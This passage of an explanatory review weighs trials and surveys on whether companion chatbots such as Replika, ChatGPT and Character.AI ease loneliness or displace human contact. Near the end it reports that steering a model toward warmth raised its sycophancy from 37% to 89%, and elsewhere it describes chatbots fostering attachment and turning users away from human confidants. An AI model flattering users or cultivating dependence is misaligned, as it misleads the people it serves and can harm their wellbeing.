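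The trial also gives a reason to be wary of users' own accounts. People who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to say it had improved their social interactions and their relationships with family and friends, yet they scored no better than others on a separate scale of social health. A follow-up survey four weeks after the trial didn't include the loneliness scale, so it can't show whether any effect on loneliness appeared later.

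### A chatbot against a fellow student

Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) ran a two-week trial with 296 first-semester students. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, they randomly assigned the students to text a supportive chatbot, text another first-year student they didn't know, or write one sentence a day in a journal. The students completed the UCLA scale before the trial and again on day 15.

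The team tried to build an ideal friend, a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, asked follow-up questions and used emojis. Li told Hepburn, in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*, that the team instructed it to behave like a perfect roommate. When the researchers had a GPT model rate about 2,000 daily conversations, the chatbot scored well above the human partners on empathy.

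404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by around 9% among students who texted each other. It fell by only around 2% among those who texted the chatbot, no more than among those who wrote a one-sentence journal. Students did report less negative mood after talking to the chatbot than after writing in the journal, which is why Li compares the chatbot to a painkiller that treats the symptom.

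The students' behaviour afterwards was consistent with this. When the chat rooms stayed open for another week, 33% of the human pairs continued, compared with 14% of the chatbot group and 3% of the journal group.

This result may differ from that of the fifteen-minute experiment, in which Jessie matched a person, because a stranger on a paid survey site can offer only a conversation, while a classmate can become a friend. About a third of the paired students exchanged contact details. A classmate can also invite someone to a study group or a game night, and De Freitas accepts in his review that perhaps only human peers can provide access to a wider social network.

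Li favours a further explanation. Students showed much less empathy towards the chatbot than towards each other, and she suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it. Smith and colleagues similarly argue that users lose something by having nobody to look after. The trial can't separate the two explanations, because a fellow student offers both a network and someone to care for.

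The human partners were also not complete strangers. They had much in common, and Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, notes that the paired students met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting. This may inflate the advantage of human company, but it can't explain why texting an attentive chatbot did no better than writing one sentence in a journal.

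### Four weeks of ChatGPT

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, ran a much larger trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a professional-sounding voice or a more expressive voice, and to have one of three kinds of conversation: any topic the person liked, a set personal topic each day, or a set impersonal one.

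Because all nine groups used ChatGPT, the trial can show whether one way of using it is better than another, but not whether using it is better than not using it. Across the whole sample, loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did socialising with other people. The researchers note that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

The personal topics came closest to what people discuss with a companion. In one, the user asked ChatGPT for help reflecting on what they were most grateful for. A later analysis of the trial, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), classified more than 40% of the conversations on personal topics as emotional support. People assigned these topics ended the month slightly lonelier than people who could talk about anything, but also slightly less dependent on the chatbot. Dependence here means feeling that one needs the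 chatbot and would be distressed without it. People in the two voice groups were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed.

These differences are tiny. The coefficients for loneliness were 0.03 or 0.04, on a 1-to-4 scale where scores had a standard deviation of 0.77. They also reflect more than random assignment, because the researchers adjusted for how long people talked, which the assigned mode affected. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day in text and 6.2 with the expressive voice. If a pleasant voice keeps people talking, and longer use makes them lonelier, then the adjustment hides some of the harm. Voice lost its advantage among people who used it longer each day.

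The trial's other main result was that people who chose to spend more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less and were more dependent on it, even after the researchers accounted for their scores at the start. Because participants chose how long to talk, other events in their lives could explain the link. Someone whose partner left in the second week, for example, would probably talk for longer and end the month lonelier even if ChatGPT had no effect. Fang told AI Frontiers, in *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions*, that it remains unclear whether loneliness increases use or use increases loneliness. The link with dependence is close to inevitable, since people tend to use something more when they feel they need it.

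The trial also included few heavy users by commercial standards. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, just above the required five, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28. Character.AI's chief executive has claimed that its users average 80 minutes a day.

Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, and the gap was 0.16 two weeks after the ban ended, though only 442 people answered that survey. If heavier use caused loneliness, the heaviest users should have benefited most from stopping. They didn't, which counts against a simple causal reading of Fang's result. People who had held an account for longer did benefit more.

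The trial mostly covers use for work, so it provides little evidence about companions, but it weakens the case that ordinary chatbot use gradually reduces loneliness.

### Five months of Replika

The best evidence for lasting relief comes from a longer study described in PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness*. The participants were apparently students, since the researchers involved their teachers. One group used Replika, while the control group attended mental health events and had access to counselling rooms and online counselling. The groups had similar loneliness scores at the start, but the Replika group was significantly less lonely after one, three and five months. It also had less social anxiety.

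This is a demanding comparison if the control group used the services on offer, and the benefit lasted about as long as it does in good human programmes. The result is hard to reconcile with the word-game trial, in which the same product made no detectable difference in three weeks, because here a gap had appeared after one month. The shorter trial's ban on sensitive topics may partly explain the difference. Participants in both studies knew which activity they had been given, and people who use an app for months in the hope of feeling less lonely may report that they do. The five-month study gives good reason to think lasting relief is possible, but one study can't show that it is typical.

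The laboratory behind the students' trial has also followed more than 2,000 people for a year, according to 404 Media, but it did not randomly assign anyone to use a chatbot.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Length | Chatbot | Comparison | When people rated loneliness | Loneliness with chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 15 minutes | Custom | Person, YouTube or nothing | Straight after the chat | Fell, as with a person |
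| De Freitas and colleagues | 7 days | Custom | Daily questions | Before and after each chat | Lower straight after chats |
| Li and colleagues | 14 days | Custom | Fellow student or journal | Day 15 | Same as journal |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 21 days | Replika | Word games | Weekly | No significant difference |
| Fang and colleagues | 28 days | ChatGPT | Other ways of using ChatGPT | End of trial | Tiny differences between groups |
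| PsyPost | 5 months | Replika | Events and counselling | 1, 3 and 5 months | Lower |

The results differ mostly because researchers asked about loneliness at different times. The experiments by De Freitas and colleagues measured state loneliness within minutes of a chat, while most of the other studies used a scale covering a person's relationships in general. The student trial is the best evidence for this explanation because it included both kinds of question. The same people, talking to the same chatbot, reported a better mood on the day but no improvement on the UCLA scale at the end.

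Time spent chatting doesn't explain the difference in results. Participants in the seven-day test spent about 105 minutes with Jessie, while those who used Replika for three weeks spent at least 200 minutes and showed no measurable benefit.

The size of the benefit also depends a good deal on the comparison. In the fifteen-minute experiment, Jessie came out 11.7 points ahead of doing nothing, but 4.9 of those points arose because people who sat alone with their thoughts became lonelier. Its lead over YouTube was 3.7 points. Bloom would compare the chatbot with having nobody to talk to, but people in that position late at night usually watch something, scroll or play a game, so YouTube and Wordle are probably fairer comparisons than doing nothing.

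Most of these participants were also paid volunteers who hadn't sought a companion. People who download Replika because they are lonely might gain more, since they have more loneliness to relieve and have chosen the product. Paid volunteers might exaggerate a benefit to please the researchers, or treat a daily chat as a chore. ChatGPT users who averaged only a few seconds over the required five minutes don't seem to have treated it as a friend to confide in.

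Custom chatbots also differ from commercial ones. Jessie and the students' chatbot had no avatar and no company trying to keep people talking, and they ran on models from 2024 or earlier. A better model might do better, but the students' chatbot already showed more empathy than the humans who outperformed it, so more empathy alone seems unlikely to close the gap. The difference between custom and commercial products can't explain the whole pattern either, because Replika, a commercial product, sometimes produced a clear benefit and sometimes no detectable one.

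### Are students the wrong people to ask?

Dunn, senior author on the students' trial, says that university students have many chances to meet people, so companion chatbots might still be valuable to more isolated groups, such as elderly adults.

The students had room to become less lonely, even though Petrova reports that most of them said they rarely felt severely isolated. Those who texted each other started from the same low level of loneliness and still improved. This weakens the argument that the students weren't lonely enough to benefit.

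Another possible explanation is that a human partner is unusually useful on a busy campus, because a text can lead to lunch the next day. That is a good reason not to expect the same benefit from pairing up housebound strangers, but it doesn't explain why the chatbot did no better than the journal, since neither could lead to lunch. In the word-game trial, whose participants were aged 18 to 72, using a companion chatbot didn't make people less lonely either, so the lack of a lasting effect isn't limited to students.

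None of these trials recruited people because they were isolated, so they don't test the most important part of Dunn's suggestion. The closest evidence comes from older people. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (Satake, Costello and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of robots, voice assistants and chatbots among people with an average age of 60 or more, and found that loneliness fell by 0.35 standard deviations. Twelve of the seventeen studies in the wider review involved people living in the community, and ten of those targeted people who lived alone.

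The estimate compares people only with their own earlier scores. In the seven-day test, the control group's ratings fell by 8.5 points, about 0.3 standard deviations, without a chatbot. Almost all of the improvement among older people could therefore have happened anyway. Satake and colleagues found one study that used a large language model, but it didn't report the averages they needed, so the estimate includes no data on modern chatbots.

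*A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes two studies of older people living alone. Among 291 people with an AI smart speaker, those who used it often were less lonely two months later. But they chose how often to use it, and people who feel better may be more inclined to chat. In a 12-week study, 50 people with chronic pain used a voice assistant twice a day, and loneliness fell significantly among those given an enhanced routine. The comparison group also had the assistant, so the study tested the effect of the routine, not of having something to talk to.

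*Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* (Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) searched the literature up to November 2025 and included only randomised trials. It found eight, of which three measured loneliness, and none of those three tested a companion app. The average effect on loneliness was −0.67, which would be better than most human programmes. But the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.57 to 1.23, so the true effect could be anything from a very large benefit to a large harm. There is too little randomised evidence to show whether companions give even brief relief to isolated older people, the group most often suggested as the exception.

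## Do chatbots take the place of human contact?

Even if a chatbot's comfort wears off by the next day, the chatbot could make its user's life worse if it leads them to see less of other people. Critics of companion chatbots fear this displacement of human contact.

The best experiment on this suggests that AI displaces some human contact, but the effect is small and most participants used AI for work. The evidence on companion chatbots comes mainly from surveys. Most of these also suggest displacement, but they can't rule out that lonely people simply use chatbots more.

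### Why one survey can't tell

A survey might find that people who confide in a chatbot every day are lonelier than people who never do. The daily users may have let their friendships lapse as they spent time with the chatbot (displacement), or they may have been lonely first and turned to the chatbot as a result (reverse causation). Something else, such as a divorce or a long illness, may also have made them lonelier and left them with empty evenings. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations because it measures loneliness and chatbot use at the same time.

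Favourable results also leave the cause unclear. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in Guangzhou, found that older people who used AI for company were less lonely than those who didn't. The AI may have helped, or livelier people may have been quicker to try it. Among the users, those who depended on it more emotionally were lonelier, but their loneliness could be a cause or a result of that dependence.

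### Following the same people

Researchers learn more by putting the same questions to the same people several times. A common method, the cross-lagged panel model, estimates two equations:

loneliness later = a × loneliness now + b × chatbot use now

chatbot use later = c × chatbot use now + d × loneliness now

The terms with a and c account for lonely people tending to stay lonely and frequent users tending to keep chatting often. If b is positive, people who chat more end up lonelier than people who started out equally lonely but chatted less, as displacement predicts. If d is positive, lonelier people go on to chat more than less lonely people who started with the same chat habits, as reverse causation predicts. Both can be positive, in which case loneliness and chatbot use reinforce each other.

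Suppose Sam and a colleague, Lee, both rate their loneliness at 5 out of 10 in January. Sam talks to the chatbot Jessie most nights, and Lee has never used one. If Sam is at 6 in May and Lee is still at 5, Sam's loneliness in January can't explain the difference, because Lee's was the same. But if Sam lost a job in March, that might explain both the extra loneliness and many of the chats. Researchers using this method can't rule out events like this unless they ask about them.

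A stricter analysis compares each person with their own average, so that permanent differences between people aren't mistaken for effects. *The relationships between social internet use, social contact, and loneliness* applied this method to 1,923 Dutch people aged 55 to 98, in four rounds of interviews over about a decade. Using the internet socially predicted slightly less loneliness later (−0.07 in standardised units), but loneliness didn't predict internet use.

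*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* (2026), a three-round study, relied on the simpler model because the software couldn't find a solution for the stricter one. Students who felt more supported by chatbots in the second round were less lonely in the third, but feeling supported also predicted more anxiety about dealing with people, which predicted loneliness. The researchers describe these as predictive links, not proof of cause.

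### Four surveys in a year

Elizabeth Dunn and Dunigan Folk, who both worked on the trial that paired first-year students, have done the largest study of this kind on chatbots. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), they followed more than 2,000 adults for 12 months. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, half of the 2,149 participants were British and the rest lived in the United States, Canada and Australia. They could answer four surveys, four months apart, and 979 answered all of them.

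Each survey asked how often people had used chatbots socially, including for company and for advice on life decisions. Between 26% and 30% had done so in each survey. Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated people felt, and separately with a broader measure of social connection.

| Measure | Did loneliness predict more chatbot use? | Did chatbot use predict more loneliness? |
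|---|---|---|
| Single question on emotional isolation | Yes | Yes |
| Broader measure of social connection | Yes | No significant link |

Loneliness predicted chatbot use on both measures, so the link found in single surveys probably arises at least partly because lonely people turn to chatbots. The evidence on whether chatbots also make people lonelier differs between the two measures. Dunn defends the single-question measure in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. She argues that social connection is a stable part of how people see themselves, so chatbot use wouldn't be expected to change it, while feelings of isolation change more easily.

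The broader measure of social connection may be hard to shift, but it can change. According to Hedrih, people who went through a breakup felt less socially connected four months later. If chatbot use harmed people's sense of connection, the effect was too weak for the study to detect, though it did detect the effect of a breakup. The analyses were also exploratory, meaning that the researchers looked for patterns instead of testing a single prediction fixed in advance, which raises the risk that one of the links arose by chance. Folk and Dunn themselves urge caution.

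A major life change could drive both loneliness and chatbot use, so the surveys included questions about moves, breakups, new relationships and new children. These events weren't followed by more chatbot use. Other troubles, such as an illness or a quarrel with a friend, could still explain the link.

Chatbot use could make people feel more isolated without replacing human contact. Sam might see Ana as often as before but find her impatient compared with Jessie. Both of Folk and Dunn's measures concern how connected people feel, not how much time they spend with others.

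In his dissertation, *When, why and for whom do social chatbots provide feelings*, Folk (2025) suggests that AI companions may be "akin to social junk food", satisfying for a while at the cost of longer-term fulfilment. Dunn compares them instead to potato chips, which are fine for someone who is starving and has nothing else. Both comparisons fit the results from the single question better than those from the broader measure.

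### A year with Character.AI

Folk and Dunn asked about chatbots of any kind. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, studied users of a companion platform and asked directly about time spent with other people. They surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. (Yutong Zhang, who led the study, also led the earlier, one-off survey of Character.AI users that prompted the comparison with a "social snack".)

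The researchers measured engagement in three ways: how far chatbots had become part of a person's daily life (which they call interaction intensity), how much the person used them for company, and how willing the person was to confide in them. They measured well-being with six statements, one about loneliness and two about belonging and support.

Use for company became more common over the year. Among the 331 people who still used chatbots at the second survey, 173 had described their relationship with them in terms of companionship at the first survey, and 217 did a year later. People who used Character.AI more intensively at the start used it more for company later, even after the researchers accounted for whether company had been their main purpose. People who start out playing with fictional characters may therefore come to rely on them for company.

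People with higher interaction intensity at the second survey spent less time with others in person. For each standard deviation of intensity, the difference was 0.17 standard deviations. Each standard deviation of in-person time, in turn, went with 0.14 more in well-being. Multiplying the two gives the drop in well-being that might run through lost human contact:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

Using chatbots for company and confiding in them gave the same figure, less than a twentieth of a point on the seven-point well-being scale. The link with in-person time was larger but still modest. Being male predicted less time with people more strongly (−0.22) than intensive chatbot use did.

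The unclear order of events is a bigger problem than the size of the effect. The researchers asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, which also supplied the figures for chatbot use and well-being in the final step of the calculation. They therefore can't show that anyone's contact with people fell during the year. Someone who moved to a new town in the eleventh month would probably see fewer people, use the chatbot more and feel worse in the twelfth, even if the chatbot had done no harm.

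The researchers accounted for well-being at the start, so the result isn't simply due to people who were unhappy all along. Chatbot use at the start certainly came before later well-being, but the two had no significant link of their own once the researchers also accounted for later use.

Zhang and colleagues respond to the timing problem with a simulation. They estimated each person's chatbot use at points between the surveys by blending the two answers:

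use in between = w × use at start + (1 − w) × use at end + random noise

They then tried values of w from 0 to 1. Higher estimated use went with lower well-being at every value, but the link weakened as the estimate gave more weight to the first survey. This is only modestly reassuring, because blending two answers adds no information about the months between them. The link would also be expected to weaken in this way if people who had recently become unhappy had started to chat more. The researchers accept that the simulation can't replace more frequent surveys.

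Only 37% of the original participants returned. Of the 743 who didn't, about 700 had left the recruitment site and the researchers couldn't reach them. Those who returned had been less happy at the start and had used Character.AI less intensively. The researchers adjusted for these differences statistically, and the pattern held with or without the 108 people who had given up chatbots.

Zhang and colleagues also point out a loss that surveys of users would miss. If Sam spends the evening with Jessie, Ana loses company too, even though she may never have used a chatbot.

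### Taking AI away

A randomised experiment can establish the direction of the effect. Most such trials introduce people to a chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano, for example, gave volunteers Replika for three weeks. Dora Zhao's team instead took AI away, because assistants were already common and the team wanted to study the effects of sustained use, she told Dolan (2026) in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*.

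Zhao and colleagues used a browser extension that blocked 36 AI sites to keep regular ChatGPT users off AI assistants for two weeks, or for one day in the comparison group. They also checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. The table gives the effect of the longer break compared with the shorter one, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect | Statistically significant? |
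|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 | Yes |
| Loneliness two weeks later | −0.16 | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | Yes |
| Sense of social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Daily time spent socialising | +0.13 | No |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | No |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | No |

The gap in time spent socialising wasn't significant on average, but it widened significantly over the two weeks. The reduction in loneliness is small, a fifth to two-fifths of what a good human programme achieves.

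Participants' comments suggest how this happened. About 8% of the comments from the 14-day group mentioned turning to people for help or conversation they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. Others described having more free time or paying more attention to the people they were with. But 42% of the comments described better social contact and another 42% reported little or no change. In a further analysis, people who socialised more, or enjoyed it more, after the first week tended to be less lonely at the end. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and it can't rule out that other changes in the first week caused both.

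The break had no significant effect on mood or broader well-being. This is almost the reverse of the trial with first-year students, in which the chatbot improved mood but did little for loneliness. Both results fit the idea that chatbots offer quick comfort while human contact does more to reduce loneliness.

There are several reasons to be careful with the trial:

- **Its size.** As Dolan notes, the researchers planned the trial to detect differences of at least 0.30 standard deviations, three times the effect on loneliness that they found. When a study finds an effect smaller than it was built to detect, the estimate is more likely to be too high.
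- **The analysis.** The researchers departed from the analysis they had registered in advance. They report that a check close to the original plan gave results of similar size and direction.
- **Uneven dropout.** About 86% of the 14-day group finished the main trial, compared with 74% of the one-day group. The researchers reweighted the results to allow for this, but no adjustment can fully recover the answers of people who left.
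- **Expectations.** Participants knew how long they had to go without AI, and some may have guessed that the researchers expected a break to do them good. Giving the comparison group a one-day break made this harder to guess. If people had been answering to please, or were cheered by the $80 bonus for staying off AI, their reported mood would probably have improved too.

Other features of the trial could make the effect look too small. Nearly a fifth of the people in the 14-day group who finished had used AI during the ban. Participants also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those most attached to it.

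The larger gap two weeks later is harder to interpret. People in the 14-day group said they were still using AI less than the others, but the usage records that some of them shared showed no significant difference. Fewer people answered that survey, so the gap may have grown by chance.

### Are companions the special problem?

Critics of companion chatbots usually worry that a simulated friend will replace a real one. In this trial, 84% of participants said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only about 3% of their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. If people become slightly less lonely when they lose a tool they use mostly for work, a chatbot doesn't seem to need a persona, a romantic role or a user who wants company to displace human contact.

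Practical questions often give people a reason to talk to each other. A cook who asks his mother how long to roast a chicken may also hear how she is doing. If he asks ChatGPT, he gets only the cooking time. Zhao and colleagues cite research showing that even brief everyday exchanges improve people's mood and sense of belonging. Since far more people use assistants like ChatGPT than companion chatbots, assistants could cause a greater total loss of contact, even if each user loses less.

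But the trial doesn't show that companions are harmless, or even that they are no worse than assistants. Four in five participants had used AI socially at some point, so part of the effect may come from losing that. Heavy companion users may also lose far more time to chatbots. Someone who spends more than an hour a day on Character.AI gives up the equivalent of several evenings a week, which might otherwise have gone to friends or to television. A fair comparison would need a trial that took companions away from their regular users.

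The trial in which Guingrich and Graziano introduced people to Replika comes closest to testing companions directly, and it found no significant effect on participants' social health or relationships. But ten minutes of use a day leaves plenty of time for friends, and the trial was too small to reliably detect an effect of 0.10. It is good evidence that trying a companion doesn't quickly do serious harm to people's social lives, but not evidence of what happens once using one becomes a habit.

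### Whom people turn to next

If chatbots displace people, it may be by changing whom users think of when something goes wrong. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* tests this. In two of its experiments, Shi and colleagues asked participants to recall an emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other, regardless of their choice. The conversations lasted five minutes, and the final analysis included 944 people.

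The AI did better than the human listener mainly among people who had asked for it. Those who wanted an AI and got one reported more empathy, enjoyment and satisfaction than people who talked to a human. Those who wanted a person but got the AI mostly rated it about the same as others rated the human listeners, though they were somewhat more satisfied. A language model also scored the AI's messages for empathy, and the scores did not differ between people who had wanted an AI and people who had wanted a person, so the difference was in how people experienced the replies.

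Talking to an AI rather than a person made people more likely to say they would choose an AI for a future emotional conversation (70.1% versus 45.5%), whatever they had first wanted. The researchers call this path dependence and suggest that people who happen to confide in a chatbot may gradually turn away from other people.

Of the 529 people who talked to the AI, 358 (68%) had chosen it beforehand, and 70% chose it afterwards. Of the 415 who talked to a person, 258 (62%) had wanted the AI beforehand, and this fell to 45.5%. The comparison is rough, since some people would change their answer if asked twice anyway. But it suggests that most of the gap between the groups arose because a short talk with a human stranger made people less likely to choose the AI.

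Fear of judgement is probably part of the reason. People who chose the AI expected it to be much less judgemental than a person, but people who talked to a human found their listener much less judgemental than they had expected. Someone who always takes bad news to Jessie never finds this out, so an unfounded fear of being judged could last for years.

But the listeners were strangers, and most people's alternative to a chatbot is a friend, a partner or a relative. The researchers acknowledge this and point to their analysis of the four-week ChatGPT trial, in which participants said at the start and end whether they would choose an AI, a human or both to discuss personal issues. That question didn't specify that the human would be a stranger.

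| Assigned topics | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| All participants | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

Because the topics were assigned at random, reverse causation can't easily explain why preferences shifted in the personal group and hardly at all in the impersonal one. The groups had different preferences about AI at the start, but the later difference between them remained after the researchers accounted for this. Talking about personal matters with a chatbot seems to make people more willing to do so again and less inclined to choose a person.

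After a month, most participants still said they would choose a human, though what people say they would do may differ from what they do. The researchers didn't record whether anyone rang a friend less often, and they describe this as an open question. The shift in preference is a plausible first step towards replacing human contact, but the trial doesn't show that people went further.

Using a chatbot can also encourage people to talk to each other. The Association for Psychological Science describes another of Dunn's experiments, in which participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have with someone. Half prepared for it with an AI, and the other half used an AI for something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. Dunn thinks the AI helped mainly by getting people to work out how to begin.

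## Do the companion features make the difference?

Dunn's participants rehearsed a difficult conversation with an ordinary AI, a task that doesn't require a chatbot that says it cares. Comforting someone may require one. A companion's warm manner, lasting character and memory of the user might be what relieves loneliness, or they might mostly create attachment.

To test whether companion features matter, researchers have to compare chatbots with each other instead of with YouTube or journaling. These experiments suggest that warmth adds a good deal to the relief people feel after a single chat. Over a month, warmth makes people more attached without measurably improving their well-being, and the chatbot's memory makes surprisingly little difference.

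### One model, three sets of instructions

In May 2024 De Freitas and colleagues randomly assigned 1,381 people to talk for fifteen minutes with Jessie, a formal assistant, or the limited bot that handled only grammar and sums. All three ran on GPT-4. The formal assistant's instructions were to be precise and brief and to avoid personal interaction.

Participants rated their loneliness before and after the chat. Afterwards they rated how heard they felt, using statements such as "The chatbot put itself in my shoes", and how well the chatbot performed, for example at keeping track of context. All the scales ran from 0 to 100.

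| Chatbot | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Fall | Feeling heard | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jessie | 36.3 | 27.5 | 8.7 | 70.6 | 82.3 |
| Formal assistant | 35.8 | 33.7 | 2.1 | 24.9 | 68.9 |
| Limited bot | 36.6 | 37.1 | −0.5 | 11.5 | 51.2 |

Jessie beat the assistant by 0.38 standard deviations and the limited bot by 0.50. The assistant helped a little, so having something capable to talk to seems to account for about a quarter of Jessie's advantage over the limited bot.

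The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference between groups runs through some intermediate step. Here it multiplies two numbers: how much more heard Jessie's users felt, and how much further loneliness fell with each extra point of feeling heard. Jessie's users scored 45.8 points higher on feeling heard than the assistant's users, and each point went with about 0.133 points less loneliness:

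45.8 × 0.133 ≈ 6.1

The same calculation for performance gives 13.3 × 0.087 ≈ 1.2. (The paper's text reports this figure for the comparison with the limited bot, but its averages fit only the comparison used here.) The two routes add up to 7.3 points, slightly more than the actual gap of 6.6, and most of that total comes from feeling heard.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers randomised which chatbot people talked to, not how heard they felt, and people rated both their loneliness and the chatbot after the chat. Someone who had cheered up for another reason might well have rated the chatbot more highly. Jessie also had a name and a notice saying that she was writing, so the experiment tests all her features together. It provides little evidence about memory, which hardly matters in a single fifteen-minute conversation.

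A bigger problem is that the researchers told the assistant to be unfeeling, and few people now use an assistant like that. If Sam tells ChatGPT that the interview went badly, it will probably sympathise. The experiment shows that a chatbot loses most of its effect on loneliness when it is cold, but not whether a companion relieves loneliness more than an ordinary, polite assistant. Testing that would require comparing chatbots with several degrees of warmth.

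### A dial for warmth

Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector to adjust how strongly a chatbot shows relationship-seeking behaviour. A language model processes text in layers. Each layer represents every word, or piece of a word, as a list of several thousand numbers called activations, which later layers use to predict what comes next. A steering vector is another list of the same length. Adding it to the activations at one layer shifts the replies in a particular direction without changing the prompt or the model itself.

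To make the vector, the researchers had language models write thousands of pairs of replies to the same message. One reply in each pair was warm: it joked, claimed feelings or experiences, and showed an interest in the user's life. The other was cool and practical. Without changing the model itself, they then adjusted the vector until adding it made the warm reply more likely and subtracting it made the cool one more likely. They tried several layers of Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model whose internals anyone can download, and chose layer 31, in the middle, because the vector changed the replies' manner a lot there without making them much less coherent.

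A multiplier, written λ, sets the dose:

new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

Suppose the activations were three numbers, (0.2, −1.0, 0.5), and the vector was (0.4, 0.1, −0.2). At λ = 0.5, the model would continue with (0.4, −0.95, 0.4). At λ = 0, the model is ordinary Llama. The trial used λ values of −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1.

Steering the models was harder than instructing them to be warm or cool, but users can undo an instruction. In simulated conversations where the user asked the chatbot to act like a close friend, or more like a tool, prompted models shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale, while steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point. In a separate test with 297 people, perceived warmth rose steadily with the strength of the steering, and the replies stayed coherent.

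Turning up the dial also made the model more sycophantic, or more likely to tell users what they want to hear. Its sycophancy score rose from 37% to 89% as the dial went from −1.5 to +1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. A warmer chatbot in this trial was therefore also a more agreeable one, and the results can't separate the effects of warmth from those of agreeableness.

The formal assistant in the fifteen-minute experiment was probably unusual. When Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models on the same dial, the median model released in 2025 matched a dose of +0.28, making it warmer than Llama, which sits at zero. A bot told to avoid personal interaction would presumably fall below zero.

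### Four weeks at five doses

The main trial began with 2,028 British adults, of whom 1,996 had at least one conversation. They talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Besides the dose, the researchers randomly assigned each person to discuss either personal matters or British politics, and to use a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations.

The table compares people who had a warm version (+0.5 or +1) with people who had a cool one (−0.5 or −1), averaged over the month.

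| What people reported (0–100) | Warm minus cool |
|---|---|
| The AI was engaging | +7.4 |
| The AI was likeable | +5.4 |
| The AI was helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling connected to and understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Relying on the AI | +2.7 |
| Comfort in telling it personal things | +2.5 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
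| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Appeal and attachment both peaked at a warmth setting of about +0.5, and people liked the warmest version less. The researchers compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. Ordinary assistants in 2025 were already not far below the peak. A full turn of the dial equals about 2.4 points on the researchers' scale, and new models were gaining nearly one point a year, so at that pace the typical assistant would have reached +0.5 within about six months. This projection is rough, since a company can change its model's manner in a single release.

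The appeal of warmth also faded. People rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cool ones after the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. The gap narrowed because ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cool ones rose by 0.19.

Attachment went the other way, with sadness at the end of each week's conversations rising by about 2 points a week across all groups, and faster with warmer versions. Much of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. The sense of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week, also faster with warmer versions. Feeling understood is closely related to feeling heard, and one theory is that companions work by making people feel heard. If feeling heard produces the relief and fades with use, the relief should fade too. Mood followed that pattern.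 Warm versions lifted it more than cool ones after a chat, but by less and less as the weeks went on.

At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye, which took time and earned them nothing extra. In the four-week trial, 44% said goodbye. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people in a parallel study who had talked to the chatbot only once, but the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people between the studies. Some people were probably just being polite, since many said goodbye even to the coldest version. Of those who did, 16% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

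None of this improved people's emotional or social health. The researchers combined standard questionnaires into a score for emotional health (mainly well-being, depression and anxiety) and one for social health (mainly loneliness and social contact). The difference between warm and cool versions was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health and 0.04 for social health (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.10). This null result is much more informative than the one from the three-week Replika trial, which could easily have missed a useful benefit. Here any advantage of warmth was almost certainly no more than a tenth of a standard deviation, much less than the quarter to half that human programmes achieve.

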